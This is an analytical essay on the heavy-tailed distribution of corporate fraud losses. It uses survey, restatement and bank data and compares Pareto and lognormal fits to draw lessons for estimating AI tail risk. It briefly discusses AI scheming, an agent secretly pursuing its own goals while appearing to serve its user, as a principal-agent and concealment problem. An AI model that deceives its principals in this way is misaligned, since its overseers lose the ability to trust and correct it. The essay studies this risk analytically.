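# Heavy-tailed corporate fraud losses and what they imply for AI tail risk

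## Fraud losses, heavy tails and the comparison with AI

Corporate fraud is deception by people inside a firm, usually for their own gain and at the expense of the firm, its owners or those who deal with it. Most cases are small. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners of 2,402 cases its members had investigated, the median loss was $104,000 and the median scheme ran for a year before anyone caught it. A typical example is an employee who bills the company through a shell supplier. Enron was an extreme case. The American energy company's false accounts came to light in the autumn of 2001, and it was bankrupt by December. The scandal also brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which checked the books of about a fifth of large listed US companies.

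Very large fraud losses are rare, but they largely determine the average. The mean loss in the ACFE survey was $1,457,000, fourteen times the median. This pattern matters for estimating the risk from AI systems because AI misbehaviour may also consist mostly of minor incidents. AI misbehaviour here means harmful conduct by an AI system that its operator did not intend, and it excludes deliberate misuse by people. If its harms are distributed the way fraud losses are, a long record of minor incidents is weak evidence of how large the average harm is.

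### Why fraud invites the comparison

Economists treat fraud as one form of the principal-agent problem, in which a principal, such as a shareholder, relies on an agent, such as a manager, who knows more about what is going on and has different goals. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) write in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* that managers who own little of the company's stock might break the law to enrich themselves even when the company loses more than it gains. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the framework to agents built on large language models. Its main case is scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to serve its user.

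The second resemblance between fraud and AI risk is concealment. Only 11 percent of the frauds in the ACFE survey involved no attempt to hide them, and in 39 percent the perpetrator created false paper documents. Accident statistics are little help in studying concealment, because an inspector can find a defective brake more easily than a theft by a bookkeeper who has altered the books.

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that one well-known AI catastrophe scenario, in which automated systems seek influence until people lose control of them, does not fit the large literature on agency failures. His objection has some force against anyone who cites that literature as direct support for worrying about AI. But the models in that literature rarely include agents more capable than their principals, and they tend to measure the extra pay an agent can extract, which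 is a small part of the harm people fear from AI. Fraud records, by contrast, show how large the losses became when real agents betrayed their principals, including in the worst cases.

### Reference classes

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate the probability or size of a new kind of event. Research on judgment supports starting with one. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff cites Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's finding that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and then adjust it. Freitas-Groff's reference classes for catastrophe from superhuman AI include the effect of humans on other species, earlier inventions that looked threatening, product defects and known extinction risks such as asteroids. They do not include corporate fraud, and corporations appear only as a measure of how much of the world's resources organisations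 control.

The estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes were chosen and how they were combined. Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. That is fair, but when estimates differ more than a thousandfold, the main task is to justify the choice of class. Anyone who uses fraud as the class has to examine what stops frauds from growing and whether it would also stop an AI system.

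Fraud might also be used more narrowly than Freitas-Groff's classes, to estimate how large the harm is once misbehaviour has happened. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes how modellers could borrow a distribution from a similar process when data on AI losses are scarce. The modeller uses the borrowed distribution, such as the delays of non-AI warehouse machinery, for most outcomes. With a small probability ε, the model instead draws from a distribution with a much heavier tail, which represents rare AI failures. The modeller refits the whole model as AI data arrive. Until then, ε and the heaviness of the tail come from expert judgment. Fraud data might help to inform that judgment, since researchers have measured the tail of fraud losses.

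### Severity, frequency and expected loss

Severity is the size of the loss from one case. Frequency is the number of cases in a given period or population. Expected loss is frequency multiplied by mean severity.

Much of the public argument about misconduct by companies or AI concerns only how often it happens. Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10 percent of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, and that 41 percent misreport their accounts in ways that go beyond clerical error. They warn that the 10 percent figure alone does not show that fraud is expensive. To estimate the cost, they multiply that figure by the average loss when fraud occurs, 15.6 percent of the guilty firm's equity value. This gives an expected loss of about 1.6 percent of all equity value a year.

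A tester's report that a model misbehaved in 1 percent of trials likewise doesn't show how large the expected loss is. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 lapses cost $10 each and the remaining one costs $10 million. The mean loss is then about $10,010 per lapse. A developer who eliminated every $10 lapse would cut the misbehaviour rate by 99.9 percent but the expected loss by only about 0.1 percent.

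### Kinds of fraud and measures of loss

ACFE sorts frauds by insiders into three kinds:

- **Asset misappropriation** is the theft or misuse of an organisation's resources, through padded expenses, skimmed cash or fake invoices. It featured in 90 percent of cases, with a median loss of $100,000.
- **Corruption** covers bribery, kickbacks, extortion and conflicts of interest. It featured in 45 percent of cases, with a median loss of $150,000.
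- **Financial statement fraud** is the deliberate misstatement or omission of material information in the accounts. It featured in only 6 percent of cases, but the median loss was $1 million. Enron belongs here.

The percentages add up to more than 100 because 38 percent of cases combined two or more kinds.

Studies of fraud also measure loss in different ways. The simplest measure is the money taken, which suits theft. False accounts need a different measure, the amount misstated. A firm that books $50 million of imaginary sales has misstated $50 million even if nobody has taken any money. A third measure is the value destroyed, which is what the firm and its owners lose because of the fraud, beyond the correction of a false price.

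*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examines 585 US enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation that began between 1978 and 2002. For each dollar by which a firm had inflated its market value, it lost on average that dollar plus another $3.08 when the truth came out. Only the $3.08 counts as destruction, because the inflated dollar was never real. Legal penalties explain $0.36 of this extra loss, and lost reputation explains $2.71, as investors, customers and suppliers demanded better terms or left.

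A tail estimated from misstatements therefore may not describe thefts or the damage to shareholders. Value destroyed is probably the measure that carries over best to AI, because an AI system can destroy value by wiping a company's database without taking money or misstating anything. But researchers usually measure only part of the value destroyed. Dyck and colleagues, for example, count shareholders' losses and leave out those of lenders, employees, suppliers and competitors.

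### Pareto and lognormal distributions

Fraud losses have a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses are far more common than under an exponential distribution. If losses followed an exponential distribution with a median of $100,000, the chance of exceeding a given amount would halve with every additional $100,000. About one loss in a thousand would exceed $1 million, and losses above $10 million would practically never happen.

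The standard heavy-tailed model is the Pareto distribution, or power law. For a minimum loss m, the chance that a loss X exceeds some amount x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for x ≥ m.

The exponent α is the tail index, and a lower α means a heavier tail. Doubling x divides the chance of a loss exceeding x by 2^α, however large x already is. That chance falls to an eighth of its previous value if α = 3, but only to half if α = 1.

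This doubling rule also explains when the mean is infinite. If we divide all losses into bands, each running from some amount to twice that amount, then moving up one band doubles the losses and divides their probability by 2^α. The band's contribution to the mean therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1−α). At α = 3, each band adds a quarter as much as the one below it, and the sum converges fast. At α = 1.1, each adds 93 percent as much, and the sum converges very slowly. At α = 1, every band adds the same amount, and because there are infinitely many bands, the mean is infinite. The variance depends on squared losses, so it becomes infinite at a higher α. Chen and Wang (2024) state in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that the variance is infinite when α is 2 or less, and the mean is infinite when α is 1 or less.

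When α is above 1 but no greater than 2, the average of a sample still settles towards the true mean, but slowly, and the usual error bars are invalid because they assume a finite variance. When α is 1 or less, the average does not settle at all. Any real sample still has a finite average, but Newman explains in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that this average can vary enormously from one sample to the next.

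Chen and Wang defend using models with an infinite mean, even though the amount of money is finite, because these models often fit the data better. They warn that cutting off the tail or substituting a lighter one can give unstable or misleading answers. A cap on losses does make the mean finite, but the mean then depends on where the cap lies. For detected frauds, they cite a tail index estimate of 0.65 from *Fraud Power Laws* (Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou, 2024), which is low enough to imply an infinite mean.

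The usual alternative to a power law is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. It is also heavy-tailed, and its mean can be many times its median, but its mean and variance are always finite, and its tail eventually falls faster than any power law. The two are hard to tell apart, partly because power laws often hold only above some minimum value, as *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) points out, which leaves fewer cases to test. That paper applied stricter tests to data sets that others had described as power laws, and some passed while some failed.

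### A worked example

Take two populations of 1,000 frauds each, both Pareto and both with a median loss of $100,000. One has α = 3 and the other α = 1.1. The median of a Pareto distribution is m × 2^(1/α), which fixes m in each case. The mean is αm/(α − 1), and the largest fraction p of cases accounts for a share p^(1−1/α) of all losses. (Newman gives the same formulas with an exponent one higher, because he works with the density.)

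| | α = 3 | α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum loss | $79,000 | $53,000 |
| Median loss | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Mean loss | $119,000 | $586,000 |
| Loss that 1 case in 100 exceeds | $368,000 | $3.5 million |
| Loss that 1 case in 10,000 exceeds | $1.7 million | $230 million |
| Share of losses due to the top 1 percent | 4.6% | 66% |
| Expected total for 1,000 cases | $119 million | $586 million |

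The two populations have the same number of cases and the same typical loss, so an investigator who looked only at those figures could not tell them apart. But the expected loss is nearly five times as large with α = 1.1 as with α = 3. Preventing the worst 1 percent of cases would save two-thirds of the money with α = 1.1, compared with less than a twentieth with α = 3.

The heavier-tailed population's mean loss is also much harder to estimate, because 53 percent of the expected loss comes from the largest 0.1 percent of cases. A random sample of 1,000 cases has more than a one-in-three chance of including none of these. A researcher with such a sample would report a mean far below the true one and would have no way to tell from the data that anything was missing.

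The choice between Pareto and lognormal matters for the same reason. A lognormal distribution can match both the median and the mean of the α = 1.1 Pareto population. The two nearly agree on the one-in-a-thousand loss, which is $33 million under the lognormal and $28 million under the Pareto. But the one-in-a-million loss is $760 million under the lognormal and $15 billion under the Pareto. ACFE has collected nearly 25,000 cases in thirty years of surveys, so its data probably don't include a loss that rare.

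## How large fraud losses are

Investigators know more about typical frauds than about the largest ones. In ACFE's 2026 survey, a quarter of cases cost less than $22,000, half cost less than $104,000, a quarter cost more than $600,000, and a fifth cost more than $1 million. Sources disagree about whether the tail index is above or below 1, and therefore about whether the uncapped mean is finite.

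### The ACFE survey

The survey gives a fuller breakdown for each of the three kinds of fraud:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset misappropriation | $20,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 | $1.2 million |
| Corruption | $30,000 | $150,000 | $800,000 | $2.0 million |
| Financial statement fraud | $198,000 | $1 million | $4.8 million | $13.9 million |

The three kinds differ in scale, but their losses are about equally spread out. In each, the upper quartile is roughly 25 times the lower one, and the mean is 12 to 14 times the median. Mixing small thefts with costly false accounts therefore doesn't fully explain the wide spread of fraud losses. Some narrower schemes have a lighter tail. Padded expense claims have a median of $35,000 and a mean of only $113,000, presumably because employees can claim only so much for travel and meals. Skimming, in which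 an employee takes cash before anyone records it, has a similar median of $45,000 but a mean of $638,000.

All of these means are too low because ACFE winsorizes its data before averaging, replacing every loss in the top 2.5 percent with the loss at the 97.5th percentile and adjusting the bottom 2.5 percent in the same way. According to the methodology section, ACFE does this for all averages and totals, including the headline mean of $1,457,000. One purpose is to stop readers from identifying the largest cases, but in a heavy-tailed distribution those cases make up much of the average. Winsorizing the Pareto population with α = 1.1 from the worked example above would cut its mean from $586,000 to about $205,000.

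The survey overstates the typical loss because ACFE asked each examiner to describe only the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Since 29 percent of the examiners had handled more than 20 cases in two years, the survey leaves out many smaller frauds, and the median fraud that examiners investigate must cost less than $104,000.

This bias affects the tail less. If an examiner reports the largest of n similar cases, the chance that the reported loss exceeds some very large amount is about n times the chance for a single case. Multiplying by n does not change how fast losses become rarer as they get larger, so α stays the same.

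Other rules leave out cases that may be large. Examiners could report a fraud only if the investigation was complete and they were reasonably sure who had committed it. Undetected frauds are therefore missing, as are frauds still under investigation, which probably include some of the biggest.

For financial statement fraud, ACFE had only 101 cases and asked for the gross amount misstated, because the losses from false accounts fall on many different parties and are hard to add up. The money people lost could therefore be much more or much less than the $13.9 million mean. The survey's well-known figure of 5 percent of revenue lost to fraud each year has an even weaker basis, since it comes from the examiners' general opinion rather than the cases.

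### Two tails that fit the same survey

A lognormal distribution has two parameters, the median and σ, which is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the loss. Its quartiles lie 1.349σ apart on a logarithmic scale, so the survey's quartiles imply

σ = ln(600,000/22,000) / 1.349 ≈ 2.45.

This lognormal curve has a median of $104,000 and puts 18 percent of cases above $1 million, close to the survey's 20 percent. Its mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), or about $2.1 million.

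The survey must contain more losses in the millions than the lognormal predicts. The lognormal's mean of $2.1 million is higher than the published mean of $1.457 million, but only the published mean is winsorized. Winsorizing the lognormal in the same way lowers its mean to $0.97 million, a third below the published mean.

A wider lognormal, with σ = 2.71, would repair the fit. So would keeping the survey's figures up to $1 million and attaching a Pareto tail with α = 0.66 above that.

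| | Survey | Lognormal, σ = 2.45 | Lognormal, σ = 2.71 | Pareto tail, α = 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share above $1 million | 20% | 18% | 20% | 20% |
| Winsorized mean | $1.46 million | $0.97 million | $1.45 million | $1.46 million |
| Loss that 1 case in 1,000 exceeds | unpublished | $200 million | $450 million | $3.1 billion |
| Mean without winsorizing | unpublished | $2.1 million | $4.1 million | infinite |

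The wider lognormal and the Pareto tail both match the published figures well, although the lognormal's upper quartile is slightly too high, at about $650,000. They roughly agree on the 97.5th percentile, at $21 million and $23 million respectively. They diverge above that point, where there are no published data. The value of 0.66 describes only losses between $1 million and $23 million, so it is not an estimate of the true tail index.

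ACFE's tables cannot help to distinguish the two models, but its raw records might, because a sample of 2,402 cases would probably contain two or three losses above the one-in-a-thousand level.

### Restated accounts

The most direct evidence on the tail comes from restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Cheynel and colleagues collected 1,173 restatements from 2005 to 2021 that probably corrected deliberate manipulation. Signs of manipulation included investigations by the company's board or the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and errors in core accounts such as revenue. They kept only cases in which the company overstated its income, and they divided each misstated amount by the company's total assets. The largest fifth of the misstatements accounted for 92 percent of the total, and the estimated tail index was 0.65.

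To get this estimate, they followed the procedure in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*. The procedure fits only the values above some threshold u. For n values x₁, …, xₙ above the threshold, the estimate is

α = n / [ln(x₁/u) + … + ln(xₙ/u)].

This is 1 divided by the average natural logarithm of the values above the threshold, each divided by the threshold. If three misstatements are 2, 4 and 8 times the threshold, the average logarithm is 1.39 and the estimate of α is 0.72. The researcher tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the smallest maximum gap between the cumulative distributions of the fitted curve and the data. In an older method, which Chen and Wang describe, the researcher applies almost the same formula to different numbers of the largest values, plots the estimates and looks for a range where they are stable.

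The researcher then tests whether a power law is plausible by simulating many data sets from the fitted power law, fitting each one in the same way, and counting how many have a larger gap than the real data. If hardly any do, the test rejects the power law. Cheynel and colleagues report that their tests cannot reject it, so a power law could easily have produced data like theirs. But other distributions might fit as well or better, since tests on a small sample may fail to reject several at once.

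Chance alone probably does not explain why the estimate is below 1. The standard error is about α/√n, which would be less than 0.07 even with only 100 restatements above the threshold. It is harder to decide what the estimate measures.

The first complication is that the ratio divides each misstatement by the company's assets. A company with $2 million in assets that overstates its income by $10 million has a ratio of 5. A company with $50 billion in assets that overstates its income by $5 billion has a ratio of 0.1, though its misstatement is 500 times larger. The sample includes companies with assets of little more than $1 million, so small firms might account for many of the extreme ratios. In that case, we could infer little from the 0.65 figure about the largest frauds in dollars.

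Detection could also distort the estimate, because if larger frauds are easier to catch, the tail of detected frauds looks heavier than the true one. If the chance of detection is proportional to the size of the fraud raised to a power β, the tail index among detected frauds is α − β, where α is the true index. For a true α of 1 to appear as 0.65, β would have to be 0.35. The chance of detection would then rise by 27 percent with each doubling in size, or elevenfold over a thousandfold range. That is conceivable for moderate frauds, but the chance cannot exceed 100 percent, and once it levels off, detected frauds have the same tail index as all frauds.

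Finally, the amount misstated in a fraud is different from the loss the fraud causes. Karpoff and colleagues found that the value destroyed is larger on average than the value falsely added to the accounts, but the ratio may well differ for the largest cases. Cheynel and colleagues attribute the heavy tail to managers who grow bolder as their frauds go undetected, but their theory is about the size of misstatements rather than losses.

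### Bank losses

Banks record the money they lose, partly because regulators require them to hold capital against operational risk. Operational risk is the risk of loss from failures of internal processes, people or systems, or from outside events. It includes fraud, but also clerical errors, lawsuits and damaged buildings. In 2002 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, collected records of more than 47,000 losses above €10,000 that 89 banks had suffered in 2001.

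Moscadelli, in *The modelling of operational risk* (2004), sorted operational losses into eight business lines, such as retail banking and asset management, and found that a Pareto-type model described the largest losses well. Chen and Wang report that the tail indices ranged from 0.7 to 1.2 and that six of the eight were below 1, which implies an infinite mean. They describe two of the six as significantly below 1, while Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, count three. The evidence for an infinite mean is therefore strong in only two or three of the eight business lines, and none of these figures separates fraud from other losses.

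The best evidence on fraud alone comes from *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques* (de Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan, 2007), which reanalysed the records of six of the banks, chosen because their data looked relatively complete. Losses from fraud by the banks' own staff had a tail index between 0.76 and 0.98 at the four banks with a published figure. Losses from fraud by outsiders had a tail index between 0.85 and 1.6 across all six banks, and above 1 at five of them. These estimates are imprecise, and none of the four for internal fraud differs from 1 by more than two standard errors.

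De Fontnouvelle and colleagues regarded tail indices at or below 1 as implausible because they imply an infinite expected loss and capital requirements far above what banks hold. That objection is weak on its own, since a curve with an infinite mean may still describe the observed losses accurately. Their stronger objection is that the usual methods for estimating tails from the largest losses make the tail look too heavy in small samples, with an error that grows roughly in proportion to the number of losses included. They therefore calculated the estimate for many numbers of losses and extrapolated to zero. For all operational losses together, fitting a curve to the full data gave indices between 0.8 and 1.15, while the corrected method gave 1.2 to 2.0. They did not publish corrected figures for fraud alone, but the same correction would probably raise the fraud indices too.

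The study also shows that passing a goodness-of-fit test can be weak evidence for a distribution. For internal fraud, the Pareto-type model and the lognormal had almost identical test results at all four banks. Their p-values were 88 and 86 percent at one bank and both about 13 percent at another, and only values below 5 percent would indicate a poor fit. The lognormal also passed at two banks where it implied an average internal fraud of less than one dollar, although every loss in the data exceeded €10,000.

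The main estimates compare as follows:

| Losses | Source | Tail index α |
|---|---|---|
| Restatements, as a share of assets | Cheynel and colleagues | 0.65 |
| Bank losses of all kinds, by business line | Moscadelli | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Internal fraud at four banks | De Fontnouvelle and colleagues | 0.76 to 0.98 |
| External fraud at six banks | De Fontnouvelle and colleagues | 0.85 to 1.6 |
| Bank losses of all kinds, corrected for bias | De Fontnouvelle and colleagues | 1.2 to 2.0 |

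Bank studies usually report 1/α instead of α, so their figures are easy to misread. For example, de Fontnouvelle and colleagues mention an earlier estimate of about 0.65 from publicly reported bank losses. That figure is 1/α, so it corresponds to an α of about 1.5, while the 0.65 found for restatements is α itself.

If fraud losses follow a power law, the tail index is probably below 2, which makes ordinary error bars on the mean unreliable. It is unclear whether the index is also below 1. All four estimates for internal fraud are below 1, but imprecision and bias could explain why, and most estimates for external fraud are above 1.

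Cirillo and Taleb avoid an infinite mean by capping losses at the value of the bank. They apply this to Moscadelli's results with a cap of 100 billion. Halving the cap reduces the average of the worst 1 percent of corporate finance losses by only 13 percent, so the cap does not need to be exact. But their calculation covers only the bank's own losses and explicitly excludes any that spread through the financial system.

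ORX, an association of financial firms that pool their loss records, has a newer and much larger collection. Its *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data 2026* (2026) covers losses at 79 banks between 2020 and 2025, and draws on a database of 1,292,110 events with gross losses of €674 billion. The average loss was about €520,000 per event, but that includes operational losses of all kinds, not only fraud.

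Fraud causes both small and very large losses. Scams that trick customers into sending money are frequent and low in value, according to ORX's *Gross op risk losses fall despite geopolitical and regulatory uncertainty* (2025). In a much larger case listed by ORX (2026), directors of a company called Zentoshin used fraudulent statements to obtain up to $695.6 million in bank loans. That is more than a thousand times the average loss, although the banks may recover part of it.

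Averages like ORX's depend on the smallest loss that banks have to report. If losses follow a Pareto distribution, excluding small ones raises the mean and lowers the number of cases but does not change α. An analyst who uses the mean loss from a dataset with a €10,000 threshold must therefore count only frauds above €10,000 when estimating frequency. Multiplying that mean by the number of all frauds would overstate the expected loss.

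### How common fraud is and what it costs

Surveys and loss databases contain only frauds that someone discovered, so they do not show what share of companies commit fraud. Dyck and colleagues used the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate how many frauds remain hidden. After the Enron scandal, new auditors, journalists and investors examined Andersen's former clients with unusual suspicion. The study compares 353 of those clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting only frauds that began before the extra scrutiny.

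The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients had committed fraud no more often than other companies, and that the scrutiny exposed all their frauds. Dividing the rate of discovery at other companies by the rate at Andersen's former clients then gives the share of fraud that normally comes to light. The best estimate is one-third, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent.

In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4 percent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by one-third, the estimated share of frauds that are discovered, implies that 10 percent were committing fraud, with an interval of 7 to 14 percent. The one-third figure assumes that Arthur Andersen's former clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies, and that the closer scrutiny they received after Andersen collapsed exposed all of their fraud. The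 first assumption has some support, since other researchers found no difference in audit quality between Andersen and its rivals, and the gap in discoveries between the two groups of companies had largely disappeared by 2004–2006. The second is probably false, because even suspicious auditors miss things, and in that case the true share of fraudulent companies is higher than 10 percent.

A more serious objection came from Joseph Grundfest, a former SEC commissioner, who argued that the paper wrongly counts honest mistakes as fraud (Fortune, 2023). Luigi Zingales, a co-author, acknowledged to the magazine that legal fraud requires intent, which only a court can establish. The objection applies most clearly to the estimate that 41 percent of companies misreport their accounts, which is based on restatements. The 10 percent figure is based on shareholder lawsuits and covers misconduct that could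 lead to a settlement of at least $3 million, which excludes many trivial claims. But companies settle for reasons other than guilt, and some of the suits concern a failure to disclose other offences, such as price fixing, rather than false accounts.

Dyck and colleagues base their cost estimate on two averages from earlier research. Detected fraud costs a company 25 percent of its equity value, mostly through lost reputation. For undetected fraud, they use 10.9 percent, the gap in annual stock returns between companies that a statistical model flags as likely manipulators and those it does not. Weighting detected fraud by one-third and undetected fraud by two-thirds gives an average loss of 15.6 percent. Nearly half of that comes from frauds that nobody has observed, and the flagged companies may have performed badly for other reasons. The estimated annual cost is 1.6 percent of all equity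 value, with an interval of 1.2 to 2.2 percent. That came to $254 billion in 2004. The more widely quoted figure of $830 billion for 2021 applies the same percentage to a much larger stock market.

An average like this doesn't show how heavy the tail is. It would be the same if every fraudulent company lost 15.6 percent of its value, or if about one in six lost everything and the rest lost nothing. The difference might not matter to an investor with shares in hundreds of companies, but it would matter a great deal to employees and lenders, because the second case involves far more bankruptcies. The estimate also leaves out employees' and lenders' losses.

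The narrow confidence interval can also mislead, because it reflects uncertainty about how common fraud is but takes the average loss per fraud as given. The frequency of fraud ranged only from 7 percent of companies in 2004–2005 to nearly 15 percent in 2000–2001. The dollar loss from a single fraud varies far more, partly because companies differ so much in size. Chen and Wang list firm size among the quantities with a tail index of about 1. If a fraud wipes out a quarter of a $1 billion company's value, shareholders lose $250 million. At a $1 trillion company, the same percentage loss is $250 billion, about as much as the estimated cost of all US corporate fraud in 2004.

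## Why a few frauds grow very large

A fraud can become very large simply because it keeps growing and nobody finds it. If the loss grows by the same percentage every month, and discovery is equally likely in any month, the final losses follow a Pareto distribution. Its tail index is the detection rate divided by the growth rate. Real frauds fit these assumptions only loosely, but the formula shows why modest differences in how fast frauds grow, or how long they stay hidden, can greatly change the average loss.

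### Growth until discovery

Suppose a fraud starts with a loss of m that grows at rate g, so after time t the loss is m × e^(gt). Suppose also that the detection rate λ is constant, so investigators are as likely to find an old fraud in the coming month as a new one. The chance that a fraud stays hidden for longer than t is then e^(−λt).

The final loss X exceeds some amount x only if the fraud stays hidden long enough to reach x, which takes a time of ln(x/m)/g. Putting this time into the formula for staying hidden gives

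P(X > x) = e^(−λ × ln(x/m)/g) = (m/x)^(λ/g), for x ≥ m.

This is the Pareto formula with α = λ/g.

The result is a power law because every doubling of the loss takes the same time, so investigators find the same share of the remaining frauds during each doubling. If losses double every year and investigators find half of the hidden frauds every year, then half of all frauds reach 2m, a quarter reach 4m and an eighth reach 8m, so α = 1. If only a quarter of the frauds stay hidden each year, α = 2.

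If α is 1 or less, g is at least as large as λ, so hidden frauds grow at least as fast as investigators can find them. The mean loss is then infinite unless something else limits their growth. If λ is larger than g, the mean final loss is mλ/(λ − g), which is very sensitive to the detection rate when the two rates are close. With growth of 5 percent a month, the mean is 2m if λ is 10 percent a month, 6m if λ is 6 percent and 11m if λ is 5.5 percent.

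*From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes* (Reed and Hughes, 2002) derives this result for any quantity that grows exponentially until it stops at a random time. The paper uses the result and its variants to explain the sizes of incomes, cities, computer files and plant genera, but does not discuss fraud. Wold and Whittle had found the same ratio in 1957 in a model of wealth, according to *Geometrically stopped Markovian random growth processes and Pareto tails* (Beare and Toda, 2017).

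Growth does not have to be steady for the tail to be Pareto. If a fraud faces a chance p of discovery in each period, and otherwise its loss is multiplied by a random factor G, then Beare and Toda show that under broad conditions α solves

(1 − p) × E[G^α] = 1,

where E means the average. Take a fraud with a 50 percent chance of discovery each year. If the loss always grows by half, α is 1.71. If instead it stays the same in nine years out of ten and grows sixfold in the tenth, the average growth factor is still 1.5 but α falls to 1.34. With the average growth factor held fixed, uneven growth pulls α towards 1 but never past it, so the condition for an infinite mean does not change.

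Differences in growth that persist over time can make a tail much heavier. Beare and Toda studied the populations of Japanese municipalities, which have a tail index of about 1.3. A model in which each municipality's growth was independent from one period to the next implied an index of 8 or 9, a much lighter tail. When they allowed growth in one period to depend on growth in the period before, the implied index came close to the real one. Similarly, an analyst who knew only the average growth rate of frauds, and assumed that each fraud's growth varied independently around it from period to period, could estimate far too light a tail.

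### A rough calculation from survey data

The ACFE survey contains enough information for a rough calculation of both rates. The median fraud lasted 12 months, and with a constant detection rate this implies λ = ln 2/12 ≈ 0.058 a month. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds that lasted up to six months and $800,000 for those that lasted 49 to 60 months. The midpoints of these two bands are 51.5 months apart, so

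g = ln(800,000/40,000)/51.5 ≈ 0.058 a month.

The loss doubles roughly once a year, and half of the remaining frauds come to light each year. The two rates are almost equal, so α is about 1.

This is only an illustration, and the full figures show how reliable each assumption is. The last column is the median loss divided by the midpoint of the band.

| Duration in months | Share of cases | Still hidden at end of band | Prediction with λ = 0.058 | Median loss | Loss per month |
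|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 | 33% | 67% | 71% | $40,000 | $13,300 |
| 7–12 | 23% | 44% | 50% | $100,000 | $10,500 |
| 13–18 | 9% | 35% | 35% | $150,000 | $9,700 |
| 19–24 | 13% | 22% | 25% | $168,000 | $7,800 |
| 25–36 | 9% | 13% | 13% | $250,000 | $8,200 |
| 37–48 | 4% | 9% | 6% | $429,000 | $10,100 |
| 49–60 | 4% | 5% | 3% | $800,000 | $14,700 |
| Over 60 | 5% | – | – | $1,115,000 | – |

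A constant detection rate is a fairly good approximation, but it predicts slightly too few very long frauds because the actual rate falls from 6.7 percent a month in the first six months to about 4 percent in the fourth and fifth years. Investigators may find the poorly hidden frauds first, leaving well-hidden ones as a larger share of those that remain, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that a fraud gets harder to find as it ages.

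The growth rate is much less certain, because the calculation compares different frauds instead of following one over time. Frauds that last five years may have been larger from the start. If every perpetrator stole a flat $10,000 a month, the median losses would roughly match the survey's for the first four years. If the detection rate were also constant, final losses would follow an exponential distribution, with a mean only 1.44 times the median. In the survey, the mean is 14 times the median. So either some frauds grow much faster than the medians suggest, or perpetrators differ greatly in how much they steal each month, and probably both are true.

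The answer also depends on which bands one compares. Leaving out the frauds that lasted six months or less reduces g to 0.046 and raises α to 1.25. Using only the later years, when detection was slower, gives an α of about 0.8. These values lie on opposite sides of 1, so the calculation cannot show whether the uncapped mean is finite.

Duration also cannot explain most of the ordinary spread in losses. If all frauds started at the same size and grew at the same rate, with α = 1, the upper quartile of losses would be three times the lower quartile. In the survey, it is 27 times the lower quartile.

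Better evidence on detection comes from frauds in company accounts, where the start and end dates are clearer. *Information Production, Misconduct Effort, and the Duration of Financial Misrepresentation* (Black, Nilsson and colleagues, 2018) uses records of 928 cases of accounting misconduct from SEC enforcement actions between 1982 and 2012 to estimate the chance that a misstatement would end in a given quarter if it had lasted until then. This chance jumped after the fourth quarter of the financial year, when auditors examine the annual accounts. Most of the jump occurred when the auditor had added explanatory remarks to the report, though such remarks usually concern harmless matters such as a change in accounting standards. A change of auditor also made misconduct more likely to end within the following year.

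Annual jumps in the detection rate barely affect the tail, because a fraud that lasts several years passes through several audits and α depends on the average rate over the whole year. Differences between frauds matter more. Black and colleagues found that misconduct lasted longer when it affected more areas of the accounts. Frauds that began in the first quarter, which gives managers the most time to prepare for the audit, lasted over five quarters longer than others. In their theoretical model, managers who gain the most from a fraud also work hardest to hide it. If that is right, and the most profitable frauds also tend to grow quickly, those frauds will have both a high g and a low λ, each of which lowers α.

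### Why perpetrators escalate

The basic formula takes the growth rate as given. Cheynel and colleagues try to explain it with a model in which a manager overstates earnings for personal gain without knowing whether the monitor responsible for detecting fraud is effective. An effective monitor can detect fraud and punish the manager, while an ineffective one never detects it. Doubling the size of the fraud more than doubles the penalty.

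The manager begins with a small fraud, which tests the monitor at little risk. If nothing happens, the manager becomes more confident that the monitor is ineffective and commits a larger fraud. The frauds keep growing for as long as the manager escapes detection, a pattern the paper calls a slippery slope.

A simplified version shows how quickly the fraud can grow. Suppose the manager initially thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the monitor is effective, and that an effective monitor catches 30 percent of frauds in each period. The manager's perceived chance of being caught in the first period is then 24 percent. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, this falls to 12 percent after five escapes, 3 percent after ten and 0.6 percent after fifteen. If the penalty is proportional to the square of the fraud's size, and the manager considers only the current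 period, the most profitable size is inversely proportional to the perceived chance of being caught. The fraud is therefore twice its original size after five escapes, eight times after ten and 43 times after fifteen.

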